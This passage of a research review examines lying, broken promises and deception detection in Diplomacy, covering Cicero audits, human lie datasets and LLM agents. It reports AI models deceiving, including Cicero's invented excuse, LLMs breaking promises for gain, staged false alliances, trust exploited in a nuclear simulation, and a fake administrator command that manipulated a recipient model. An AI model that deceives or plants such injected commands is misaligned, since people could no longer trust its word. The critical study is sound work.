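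Whether "largely honest" is a fair description therefore depends on what a promise is supposed to do. Cicero's messages mostly match its current plan, which is unusually honest for a Diplomacy player, but they don't commit it to anything. Park and colleagues also quote Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. That claim is harder to defend, because Cicero chooses its attacks deliberately, including attacks on players it has promised to leave alone.

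In one of their examples, a technical fault had kept Cicero out of a game for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents couldn't prevent this, because no order would make the statement true or false. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases associated with invented personal details, such as "timezone" and "internet", but this answer got through. The players didn't know at the time that Cicero was an AI, so they had no particular reason to doubt this answer.

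### An audit of 24 games

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how Cicero communicates in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, recruited from Diplomacy forums, and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Players had ten minutes to talk on each turn, and games typically lasted 14 movement turns. The human players knew from the start that they would face an AI, unlike those in the league.

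Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance.

The human players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. Cicero couldn't be asked to mark its own lies, so the researchers also built a program that extracts promised moves from messages and compares them with the sender's final orders. If France promises to move to the Mid-Atlantic and goes elsewhere, the program counts a broken commitment, even if France only changed its mind. Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that this is justified because an unannounced change also leaves the listener with a false belief.

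| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

People broke their commitments about twice as often per message as Cicero did, but Cicero wrote about 205 messages per seat in each game and people only 107. On average, a Cicero broke 1.3 commitments per game and a person 1.4. These figures suggest that Cicero and a human neighbour are about equally likely to break their word at some point in a game.

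The program is also unreliable. When experts checked 4,792 messages, they agreed with 20 of the 39 broken commitments it had flagged and found eight that it had missed. It can misread a conditional offer as a firm promise, and it can't detect a false offer of alliance that mentions no particular move. People often lie about relationships in this way, so it may undercount their deception more than Cicero's. (A different approach, in *Should I Trust You?* (2025), uses Cicero's own estimates of value to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.)

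The players said that 318 of their messages were lies. Of these, 273 went to Cicero, about 5.3% of what they wrote to it, and 45 went to other people, about 2.0% of what they wrote to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it didn't hold grudges. If so, the players treated Cicero much as the deviators treated the Baseline Negotiators, which never learned from broken contracts.

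### Honest messages that people doubted

People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. The broken commitments would suggest the opposite. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and only 17% agreed that the AI players had.

Cicero's contradictions may have contributed. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the audit's researchers, calls Cicero's messages over a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. The audit's count of broken commitments doesn't support so strong a criticism, but it only includes messages that contain a recognisable move. A player who received several friendly messages but no cooperation might well agree with May without being able to point to a broken promise.

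The audit also measured persuasion. Before each turn's talks, people entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents. They counted a suggestion as successful if the player who received it made the suggested move and hadn't initially planned to.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

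People and Cicero both made suggestions in around 8% of their messages, but other people were about twice as likely to follow a person's suggestion as one from Cicero.

This doesn't mean that Cicero's suggestions were worse. The players tried to work out which powers the AI controlled, and they became fairly good at it. Their guesses scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bakhtin and colleagues had kept Cicero's identity secret in the league because they expected players to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent to attack it. A suspicious player might reject a sensible proposal from Cicero that they would accept from a person.

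Cicero's filters can't properly account for recipients who doubt its messages. They predict a recipient's reaction from how people responded to messages in human games, where readers generally assumed a person had written them. If France knows it is dealing with Cicero and discounts what it writes, Cicero will overestimate both the effect of its promises and how much it gives away by telling the truth.

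### When Cicero can say less

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats to see how much its messages contribute. Only three of the seven players in each game could send messages. In a third of the games, those three used ordinary language. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through. In the rest, the program replaced their messages with random ones sent between the same two powers in the same game year of earlier Diplomacy games.

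The kind of message made almost no difference to the agents' results. Agents limited to game actions did best, but finished only 0.2 supply centres ahead of those sending random messages, with a 95% interval from 0.5 behind to 0.9 ahead. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. USC Viterbi presents these results as evidence that negotiation contributes little to Cicero's success.

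That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The main comparison was with random messages, not with a complete ban on talking, and all the agents were copies of Cicero. In simulations by Bakhtin and colleagues, a Cicero that sent no messages and ignored those it received scored 10.5% against six ordinary Ciceros, well below an equal share. So some ability to communicate seems to help, even if the exact words matter little between copies of the same agent.

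People might respond very differently to random messages, since they would notice at once that a neighbour's replies made no sense. The audit didn't restrict Cicero's messages in its games with people. The researchers planned another five to ten games with people in which Cicero could discuss only moves, to see whether it would still win as often.

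## How people lie and spot lies in Diplomacy

In the audit of Cicero, people doubted one another's messages more often than the senders marked them as lies, but those totals don't show whether people doubted the right messages. Games with no AI player give better evidence of how well people distinguish lies from honest promises, and of whether the wording of a message contains clues to deception.

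### How language changes before a betrayal

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. The researchers used players' orders to identify friends and enemies. Two players counted as established friends if they gave each other support at least twice in succession, over at least three seasons (the game's spring and fall turns). A friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, such as invading the friend's territory or supporting an enemy. Whoever attacked first was the betrayer. The researchers ignored bounces in empty regions, because allies sometimes arrange them.

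The chance that a friendship would end fell from 35% after two seasons of cooperation to 23% after ten or more. To separate the effects of language and time, the researchers paired each betrayal with a friendship that never broke down, of similar length and at a similar point in a game. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act, when the victim was still cooperating.

In one game, Germany offered to support Austria's armies if they moved east. Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through", and then invaded Germany. Over a whole friendship, eventual betrayers generally wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and they used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did. Betrayers and their victims also tended to send unequal numbers of messages. Victims were slightly less polite than betrayers, though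 that difference could easily be due to chance.

As the attack approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests. Players who talked more and more about future plans were also more likely to be betrayed.

Niculae and colleagues offer two explanations for the change in politeness. A player who has already decided to attack may stay polite for a while to hide the plan. Or the victim's blunt requests may make the alliance less attractive and bring the attack forward. If the second explanation is right, France could keep England's friendship longer by asking for less, but if England has already decided to attack, France's tone won't help. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it only finds correlations between language and behaviour.

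These signs are weak. A statistical model that used them to classify seasons by whether the friendship would end in betrayal or last was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for chance. Suppose France is 70% confident that England will stay out of the Channel, and the model is equally accurate for loyal allies and betrayers. If the model predicted betrayal, France's confidence would fall to 64%. In the earlier Channel game, that would change France's decision at t = 2.5, where it needs 67% confidence, but not at t = 2, where it needs 50%.

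Predicting when the attack would come was harder. Only 14% of the seasons in this test came just before a betrayal. For rare events like this, researchers often report two figures: precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that get a warning. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The model's F1 was 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a model that warned every season, which would have 100% recall and 14% precision. About two fifths of the false alarms came within two seasons of the last friendly act, so some of them were just early.

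The researchers say that their model did better than the victims, who failed to see the attack coming. But the way they chose the data guarantees that the victims failed, because every victim in it was still cooperating shortly before the betrayal. A player who saw an attack coming and struck first would appear in the data as the betrayer. To measure how well people detect deception, researchers have to ask players what they believe.

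### Asking both players about each message

The University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* dataset, which Denis Peskov and colleagues released in 2020, contains 17,289 private messages from 12 games. Senders marked each message as true or as a lie when they sent it, and recipients marked whether they believed it, though some messages have no recipient label.

In one conversation in the dataset, Russia proposed an alliance to Turkey in spring 1901, and Turkey suggested that both keep out of the Black Sea. Russia agreed. It marked both its proposal and its agreement as lies, and Turkey believed both. By fall 1902, Turkey was asking Russia to take its fleet out of the Black Sea. The next spring, Russia apologised for missing the message and marked that reply as true. In 1905 it apologised for stabbing Turkey.

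Senders marked 842 messages as lies, or 4.9% of all messages. A keyword search in *Should I Trust You?* classed 286 of these as lies about moves because they contained words such as "support" or "attack". It classed a few dozen more as false excuses, false declarations of friendship or withheld information. More than half of the lies contained none of the keywords. The search is crude, but it suggests that a study limited to promised orders would miss a large share of what players consider lies.

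The dataset still relies on players to judge and report their own honesty. England might write "I should be able to stay out of the Channel" while keeping open the option of attacking there, and the player would have to mark that message as either true or false. *PU-Lie* (2025) trains a lie detector on these games and allows for some of this uncertainty by treating messages without a lie label as a mixture of truths and lies.

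The players were also volunteers who knew that researchers were studying them. Having to mark every message may have made them think harder than usual about lying or being lied to. With only 12 games, a few unusually honest or dishonest players could noticeably change the overall rate of lying.

### Why accuracy is misleading when lies are rare

In the two games the Maryland researchers set aside for testing, 2,475 messages had a usable judgement from both players, and 207 of them (8.4%) were lies. The recipients caught 42 of the lies and doubted about 125 true messages. The table compares their record with that of two simple rules.

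| How the recipient judges messages | Lies caught | True messages doubted | Accuracy | F1 for lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the players did | 42 of 207 | about 125 of 2,268 | 88.3% | 22.5% |
| Believes everything | 0 | 0 | 91.6% | 0% |
| Doubts everything | 207 | 2,268 | 8.4% | 15.4% |

The players judged 88.3% of messages correctly, but they would have been right more often if they had believed every message. They caught only 20% of the lies, and three quarters of the messages they suspected of being lies were true.

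The players' suspicions were still useful, since about 25% of the messages they doubted were lies, compared with 7% of those they believed. Accuracy counts a missed lie and a false suspicion equally, but they can do different amounts of harm. France may lose Brest by believing a false promise, whereas doubting a true one may only keep a fleet at home for a turn. The players caught 42 lies that they would have missed by believing everything, but they also doubted about 125 true messages. Suspicion was therefore worthwhile if a missed lie did at least three times as much harm as a false suspicion, assuming that a suspicious player could take precautions that worked.

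The researchers trained several computer models on the other games. The best one used the message, the earlier conversation and the difference in strength between the two players. It detected 38 of the 207 lies. *Should I Trust You?* reports its F1 as 20.7%, slightly below the players' score, which was also low at 22.5%.

### The lies that people and models miss

The model and the players mostly caught different lies. Both caught ten lies, the players alone caught 32, and the model alone caught 28. Neither caught the other 137, about two thirds of the total.

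Players had an advantage over the model in spotting lies when they could check a claim with someone else. In one case, a player denied having said something that Turkey had reported. The recipient could compare the denial with Turkey's account, but the model had only the conversation between the recipient and the player who denied it. Players were worse than the model at spotting lies in long apologies, promises of lasting alliance, and claims that a third player was spreading false information. In one message, a player apologised for an earlier stab and proposed working together to stop France from winning. The recipient believed it, but the model classed it as a lie.

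Specific promises seem easier to judge. Half of the lies that both the players and the model caught contained the word "support", which was rare in the other messages. A recipient can check a promised support order against the position on the board, but has little to check in a promise of friendship.

Players who wrote "sincerely" or "frankly" were more likely to be lying, as were those discussing contested regions such as Budapest and Sevastopol. Words such as "dude" and "why" were more common in honest messages. A list of these words would probably become less useful once players knew about it, because liars could easily avoid the ones associated with lying.

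Earlier messages can expose a lie that looks harmless on its own. In one case, France told Austria that it was worried about an alliance between Russia and Turkey. Austria believed this, as did a model that read only that message. A model that also read the preceding question, about whether Austria and Turkey were working together, recognised the lie. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) also describes using earlier dialogue as a promising way to detect deception in a game where players have hidden roles.

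### What makes recipients suspicious

Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, used the Maryland games to test which kinds of message recipients tended to believe, taking into account the particular game and the length of the conversation. Human annotators labelled sentences by whether they discussed the sender's own moves, the recipient's or another player's, and whether they gave reasons or were friendly. The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to the rest of the messages.

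Recipients were less likely to believe messages in which senders discussed their own moves or were friendly. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that such messages benefit the recipient least, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Recipients may have doubted talk of the sender's own moves for a simpler reason, which is that it can be a lie. For example, France has more reason to doubt England's claim that its fleet will go to the North Sea than a question about France's plans, which can hardly be a lie.

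Friendliness may arouse suspicion because experienced players have learned to distrust it, which would fit the finding that betrayers write more positively. But the new study measured only whether recipients believed messages, so it doesn't show that friendly messages were more often false. It also doesn't show that England would gain trust by being less friendly, since England might write warmly because France already seems wary.

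The classifiers learned from annotated sentences that senders had marked as true, but the final analysis also applied them to lies. The classifier for friendliness was right 76% of the time. The one for reasoning often failed to recognise sentences that gave no reasons, so the apparent effect of reasoning on trust is especially uncertain.

Labels describing how someone negotiated did little to help models predict whether a recipient would doubt a particular message. The F1 for doubted messages was 6.2% without the labels and 7.2% with all of them. The models reached about 94% accuracy, but recipients doubted only 4.3% of messages, so always predicting no doubt would be about 96% accurate.

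The study had more success predicting which of two players in a conversation would finish with the higher score. Its best model combined information about the players' negotiation and progress with measures of how central each player was in the network of conversations, and it was right 79% of the time. A model using only the network measures was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

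This result doesn't identify a way of negotiating that wins games. The paper says the fuller model uses players' current scores, and a player who is already ahead is more likely to finish ahead. Being central to the network may also result from success, since other players have good reason to write to a strong power.

### Asking whether an offer is too good to be true

Most of these methods rely on wording, so they can miss a polite, plausible lie. *Should I Trust You?* adds an estimate of what each player stands to gain. Its detector converts a message into a formal representation of who is asking whom to do what, and then into Diplomacy orders. It then uses Cicero's value function to estimate how well each player would do if they followed the proposal, and if one of them did something else. These are counterfactual values, because the players may never give these orders.

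In the paper's main example, Austria tells Italy that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks Italy to support the Austrian unit there. Austria is really planning to take Trieste from Italy. Italy had been considering an attack on Vienna. The detector calculates three differences, which the researchers name after the stages of a scam:

- Bait is how much better Italy does by supporting Serbia than by attacking Vienna, if Austria keeps its word. Here it is 0.054.
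- Switch is how much Italy loses if it gives the support and Austria attacks Trieste instead of holding. Here it is 0.102.
- Edge is how much better Austria's attack on Trieste turns out if Italy gives the support than if Italy attacks Vienna. Here it is 0.011.

The offer is attractive to Italy if Austria is honest, harmful to Italy if Austria is lying, and useful to Austria if it plans to attack. A small neural network combines numbers measuring these three effects with a numerical summary of the message's text, produced by the language model BERT, and estimates the probability that the message is a lie.

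An honest offer can have all three features too. In the Channel game with t = 2, suppose France plans to go in, and England proposes that both stay out. If England is honest, France gains 1 point by agreeing, so the bait is 1. If England goes in instead, France gets 0 rather than 3, so the switch is 3. An attacking England gets 2 points if France stays out and 1 if it doesn't, so the edge is 1. Yet England has no reason to attack if France agrees, because staying out would give it 3. The self-committing test depends on the difference between what England gets by keeping its promise and what it gets by breaking it, which none of the three numbers measures.

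This may be one reason the three numbers work poorly by themselves. A rule that flagged messages when all three were above a threshold had a precision of 14.0% and a recall of 42.9%. A weighted sum of the three had a higher precision, 25.0%, but a recall of only 21.4%.

The full detector was much more precise. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from the Maryland games, including 80 lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, which received the board, the message and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender.

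| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual detector | 95.0% | 23.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama, asked whether predicted orders match the message | 14.7% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Flagging every message | 8.0% | 100% | 14.8% |

The detector flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19. It missed 61 lies. In 41 of these it found no proposal to analyse, and in the other 20 it misread the proposal. When people corrected the misreadings, recall rose to 30.0%. On messages that explicitly proposed moves, recall was 41.3% and precision 86.8%.

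Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly half of all messages when asked directly, and 412 of those were true. It tended to flag a message as a lie if Cicero predicted different orders, although a player often has several reasonable moves. Adding the bait, switch and edge values to the prompt made it flag even more messages, and its precision fell to 8.1%, about the same as random flagging. The model is small and dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well current language models would do.

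The detector's 95% precision is based on only 20 warnings, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. The researchers also took the training and test messages from the same 12 games and don't describe keeping each game's messages in a single set, as the Maryland researchers did. If one player's lies were in both sets, the detector could have learned to recognise that player's style. The paper compares the detector with the human F1 of 22.5%, but that figure comes from the two Maryland test games, not these 1,000 messages, so the comparison is approximate.

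It's also unclear how much the counterfactual values contribute, because the researchers tested them without the text but didn't run the reverse test. The text matters a good deal, since replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model, raised recall to 41.3% and lowered precision to 76.7%.

The detector's only false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet defending Sweden against England. Germany kept its promise, but the alarm was reasonable because Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia.

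The researchers suggest using such warnings to make players stop and reconsider an offer. They haven't yet tested whether the warnings would improve players' decisions in live games. The detector misses three lies in four, so a player who gets no warning still has reason to be wary.

### Honest promises that players later drop

In a second test, on webDiplomacy games where nobody had marked lies, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages. Human reviewers compared the senders' promises with their final orders and agreed with 73% of the flags. Some of those messages may still have been honest promises that the sender later dropped.

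Suppose England and France have supported each other for years, and England then promises to leave Brest alone. Each measure of deception would treat what happens next differently.

| What England does | Sender's own label | Promise compared with orders | Betrayal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never means the promise, and attacks | Lie | Broken | Betrayal |
| Means the promise, then changes its mind and attacks | True | Broken | Betrayal |
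| Never means the promise, but finds no good moment to attack | Lie | Kept | Lasting friendship |
| Makes no promise, and attacks | No message to label | No promise to break | Betrayal |

These differences make the figures hard to compare. For example, people marked 4.9% of messages as lies in the Maryland games, while the audit of Cicero found broken commitments in 1.5% of messages between people.

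If most broken promises were lies from the start, it would help France to study England's wording and ask other players whether England told them the same story. If most were changes of mind, France would do better to watch for new opportunities on the board and talk to England again shortly before writing orders. A study could measure how common each is by asking senders, when they hand in their orders, whether they still intend to keep the promises they marked as true.

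## How language models keep and break promises

Researchers can ask a language model about its intentions on every turn. The framework in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (August 2025) does this after each turn's private talks, before the models write their orders. It prompts the general-purpose model playing each power to list the moves it has agreed to and say whether it intends to carry them out.

The researchers don't report using these notes to separate lies from changes of mind. They counted broken promises by comparing messages with orders. The rate reached 78% for some kinds of promise, but not all of the broken promises were betrayals.

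### Putting the board into words

The framework describes the position in text. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that the player doesn't own. The model also receives its goals, its private diary and a label, on a five-step scale from Enemy to Ally, for its relationship with each of the other powers. The model chooses these labels itself and updates them after the talks.

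In the main tests, the models negotiated for three rounds a turn, all writing at once in each. Each model then summarised the talks for its own later use. The prompt includes a warning that the model won't see the full log when it writes orders, so it can easily lose track of a promise it leaves out of the summary.

The prompt for orders lists the moves a model's units can make and the support they can give each other. It doesn't list the support they could give to other powers, which the model has to work out from the map. If a model gives an unusable order and a retry fails, the unit holds. The prompt's descriptions may also contain mistakes. The paper's sample for an Italian army in Venice lists Tyrolia as one of the nearest supply centres, which it isn't.

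The tested model always played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, Mistral AI's 24-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score over 20 games, 41.2, on a scale that rewards survival, supply centres and early wins. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close with 40.6.

When the researchers repeated the test without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points. They suggest that o3 had formed good relationships in the games with messages and was reluctant to take its allies' territory. If so, unenforced promises were restraining the strongest player. But scores varied so much from game to game that chance could easily produce this change.

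### How often France broke its word

The researchers tracked the promises of four models released in 2025, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, picked out the promises and sorted them by type. Another copy compared them with France's orders on the same turn. The table gives the share of promises that GPT-4o judged broken.

| What France promised | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
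|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack, or to protect | 34% | 19% | 49% | 29% |
| To stay out of a conflict | 25% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| To join an attack | 62% | 60% | 62% | 78% |
| To support a unit | 74% | 66% | 72% | 76% |

Overall, Kimi-K2 broke the largest share of its promises (51.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest (35.2%). Part of the gap comes from the kinds of promises they made. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises, it would have broken about 40% of them.

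The researchers think the pattern across types of promise suggests that models understand what they give up strategically by keeping a promise, because they most often keep the promises that restrict them least. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep some promises by accident. In spring 1901, the French fleet in Brest can hold or move to the Channel, the Mid-Atlantic, Picardy or Gascony. If France forgot its promises and picked one of these five orders at random, it would break a promise to stay out of the Channel 20% of the time and a promise to go to Picardy 80% of the time. Those rates are not far from the ones in the table.

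If France ordered every unit to hold, it would keep even more of its promises to stay away, but it would break every promise to attack or give support. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time under the simplest prompts.

### Lies, mistakes and changes of plan

The models probably tried to keep some of the promises they broke. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders. That is too few to explain most of the broken promises of support, but support orders were especially likely to be invalid. If France tries to support an English attack on Belgium and writes the order wrongly, its army holds, just as it would if France had never meant to help.

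Models also tended to repeat old orders. In a separate test with Devstral-Small playing every power, more orders succeeded when the researchers removed the record of earlier turns from the prompt. A player that copies last turn's orders will break most promises to do something different.

The counting method adds its own errors. GPT-4o had instructions to treat phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as possible promises, and to count a failure to act as a breach. It checked only the current turn's orders, so if France promised in spring to support England in the fall, GPT-4o could count the promise as broken before it was due. It also had no instructions to check whether the other player had met any condition attached to the promise, or had agreed to a different plan later in the same talks.

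The researchers also did not report checking these judgements against people's. They ran GPT-4o three times on 50 messages, with different amounts of randomness, and the runs agreed 84% of the time. The paper reports a kappa of 0.5, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. Runs of the same model can also agree because they make the same mistake.

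If three quarters of the support Mistral-Small promises never arrives, England shouldn't plan an attack that depends on it, whatever the reason. The reason matters more when England decides how to respond, because threatening punishment can deter a model from lying but won't help it write valid orders.

In the audit of Cicero, the 1.5% rate of broken commitments between people was a share of all messages, most of which promised nothing. We therefore cannot conclude from it that models betray people's trust dozens of times more often than people do.

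A better measure would account for who gains from a broken promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) argues that an overall lying rate can't distinguish a model that exploits others' cooperation from one that breaks its word to make everyone better off. In its experiments, models publicly announce an action and then privately choose one. The games have known payoffs, so the researchers can list every chance to gain by breaking a promise and see which ones a model takes. They found that frontier models "easily break public promises for self-interest", in the words of the paper's title.

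The same distinction applies in Diplomacy. In the Channel game with t = 4, if England stays out, France gains 1 point by breaking its promise and England loses 3. With t = 2, France would lose a point by breaking its promise, so doing it suggests a mistake or a fear that England would go in. If France promises to move an army from Picardy to Burgundy but keeps it in Picardy to support England into Belgium, both countries may benefit. The Diplomacy count treats all three as broken promises. Diplomacy has no table of payoffs, but researchers could use a value function like Cicero's to estimate who gained.

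### Attacks that were no accident

In some games, a model's private notes show that it did not break a promise by mistake. Kimi-K2, playing France in fall 1906, told Italy to withdraw two armies or face an invasion. In return, it offered "peace with a secure Italian boot" and said France would move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied, but France attacked in spring 1908. Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany could take Rome and disrupt Italy's position in the south.

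The attack was deliberate, but the diary entry doesn't show that France was already planning it in 1906. Italy had accepted terms that let a French army in next to Rome. France may have made the offer sincerely, then attacked because the army's position gave it such a good opportunity.

In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey accepted, although it could have defended itself. Russia then moved on to Ankara. Turkey kept asking for cooperation, and even passed Russia information about Italy, until it lost its last centre in fall 1905. Giving up Constantinople had made the ceasefire less credible, because Turkey was then less able to retaliate.

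In the researchers' reading, Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. But they chose these two games as illustrations, and Kimi-K2 played a different power in a different position each time.

*We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), an early account from Every, the publication behind the project, reports that the most successful models learned to lie and betray. It uses "learned" loosely, since nobody trained the models on the game. It also describes o3 keeping up false alliances for dozens of turns, while Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat. The four models whose promises the researchers counted did not include o3 or any Claude model. To show that o3's alliances were false from the start, someone would have to check what it wrote about its intentions in the early turns.

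### Winning over a hostile player

Kimi-K2, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's model gave another player the same relationship label they received from that player 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4o gave a less friendly label than it received in more than 40% of cases, for example calling a player an enemy when that player called it neutral. As they gained supply centres, most models increasingly labelled everyone else an enemy, while the other players' labels for them stayed closer to neutral. A growing France might therefore attack an England that is still willing to cooperate.

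The researchers also tested whether talk could change these labels. They set up a position in 1920 in which Mistral-Small played all the other powers, and all of them considered Turkey an enemy. They tried several models as Turkey and gave each model one turn of negotiations to improve its relationships using an assigned method. They ran 20 trials of each method and counted a success whenever a power raised its label for Turkey above Enemy.

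Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but lies still succeeded only 11% of the time. When Turkey's messages included a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey, they succeeded 31% of the time and shifted the labels more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved almost nothing without the fake command.

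The experiment measured what the recipients wrote about Turkey, not whether they stopped attacking it. It also tested only one small model as the recipient, with no instructions about resisting manipulation. The fake command works because a language model receives other players' messages and its own instructions as text and can confuse the two, not because the command gives anyone a reason to trust Turkey. A person reading the same message would probably just be puzzled.

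### Sounding like a human negotiator

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares how language models and people negotiate. A language model labelled messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, expressing personal thoughts, paying compliments and offering reassurance.

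People who used any of the eight tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was highest for discussing moves, at 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains. For the other seven tactics, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.20. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers throughout the game.

These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains. People who wrote more used more of every tactic, and a player whose attacks are going well has more moves to discuss and more partners to discuss them with. The researchers adjusted some of their comparisons for message length and for supply centres, but these adjustments can't account for every advantage a successful player has.

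Li and colleagues suggest that talk about moves is a costly signal of cooperation because it is hard to fake, but this seems doubtful in Diplomacy. Sharing a real plan is risky, but England can describe a false one to France without that risk, and a detailed lie may help England more than a vague one.

To compare models with people, the researchers took 1,000 conversations from human games and had three small models write the next reply. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models had trouble matching people's use of personal thoughts and reassurance.

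Further training on 18,420 human messages made the models write more like people. The researchers selected messages from phases in which the writer's supply-centre count rose, whether or not the messages were true. If England promised to leave Brest alone and then captured it, the false promise could count as an example of good negotiation. Cicero's developers, by contrast, tried to remove suspected lies from part of their training data. The models in this study wrote single replies and never gave orders, so the results can't show whether a more human style makes a model more reliable or only more convincing.

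### Announcements in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a game where both sides announce an intention and then act simultaneously. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed itself and its rival, forecast the rival's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

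The models' signals matched their actions about 70% of the time. The rate was between 72% and 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 but only 50% for Gemini. How often Claude's actions matched its signals depended heavily on how severe the action was.

| Severity of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
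| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude built up trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. That would fit the theory of reputation, but a rival can't tell from these percentages how far to trust a signal of low-level action. Suppose Claude signals low-level action 100 times, keeps to it 90 times and takes middle-level action the other ten. It also signals middle-level action four times and keeps to it every time. Then 71% of its middle-level actions are more aggressive than announced, but a rival deciding whether to believe a low-level signal needs to know that 90% of those signals are true.

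Some mismatches between signal and action weren't deceptive. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games, though accidents were rare on any given turn. In one game, GPT-5.2's signal matched its choice of a large nuclear campaign, but an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Payne nevertheless presents that turn as the moment when GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for empty threats.

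The models also wrote about how their rivals saw them. After an accident of its own, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it unpredictable, and called this an opportunity. It also misread Claude, treating the gaps between Claude's signals and actions as poor self-control. Payne describes such assessments as unprompted, but the procedure required models to assess their rivals and themselves every turn. The assessments show that the models can reason about others' beliefs when asked, but don't show that they would do so during an ordinary negotiation.

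The models did not always use their own analysis. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast something milder and lost.

A known deadline seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. As in the theory of repeated games, a final turn gives a player less reason to protect its reputation. But each deadline came with a particular scenario, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects.

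Payne's results transfer poorly to Diplomacy, partly because Payne's game had only two players. Every contest produced a winner and a loser, so the players had little common interest that would make their signals believable. In Diplomacy, England and France can help each other against Germany, and Germany can offer either of them a better deal or join in punishing a betrayal.

A signal in the simulation Payne describes isn't a promise that another player has accepted in exchange for something. Payne says each model forecasts its rival's behavior before the two choose their signals and actions, so a signal could affect only the rival's later decisions. In Diplomacy, England hears France's promise before writing its orders, so a lie can work on the same turn.

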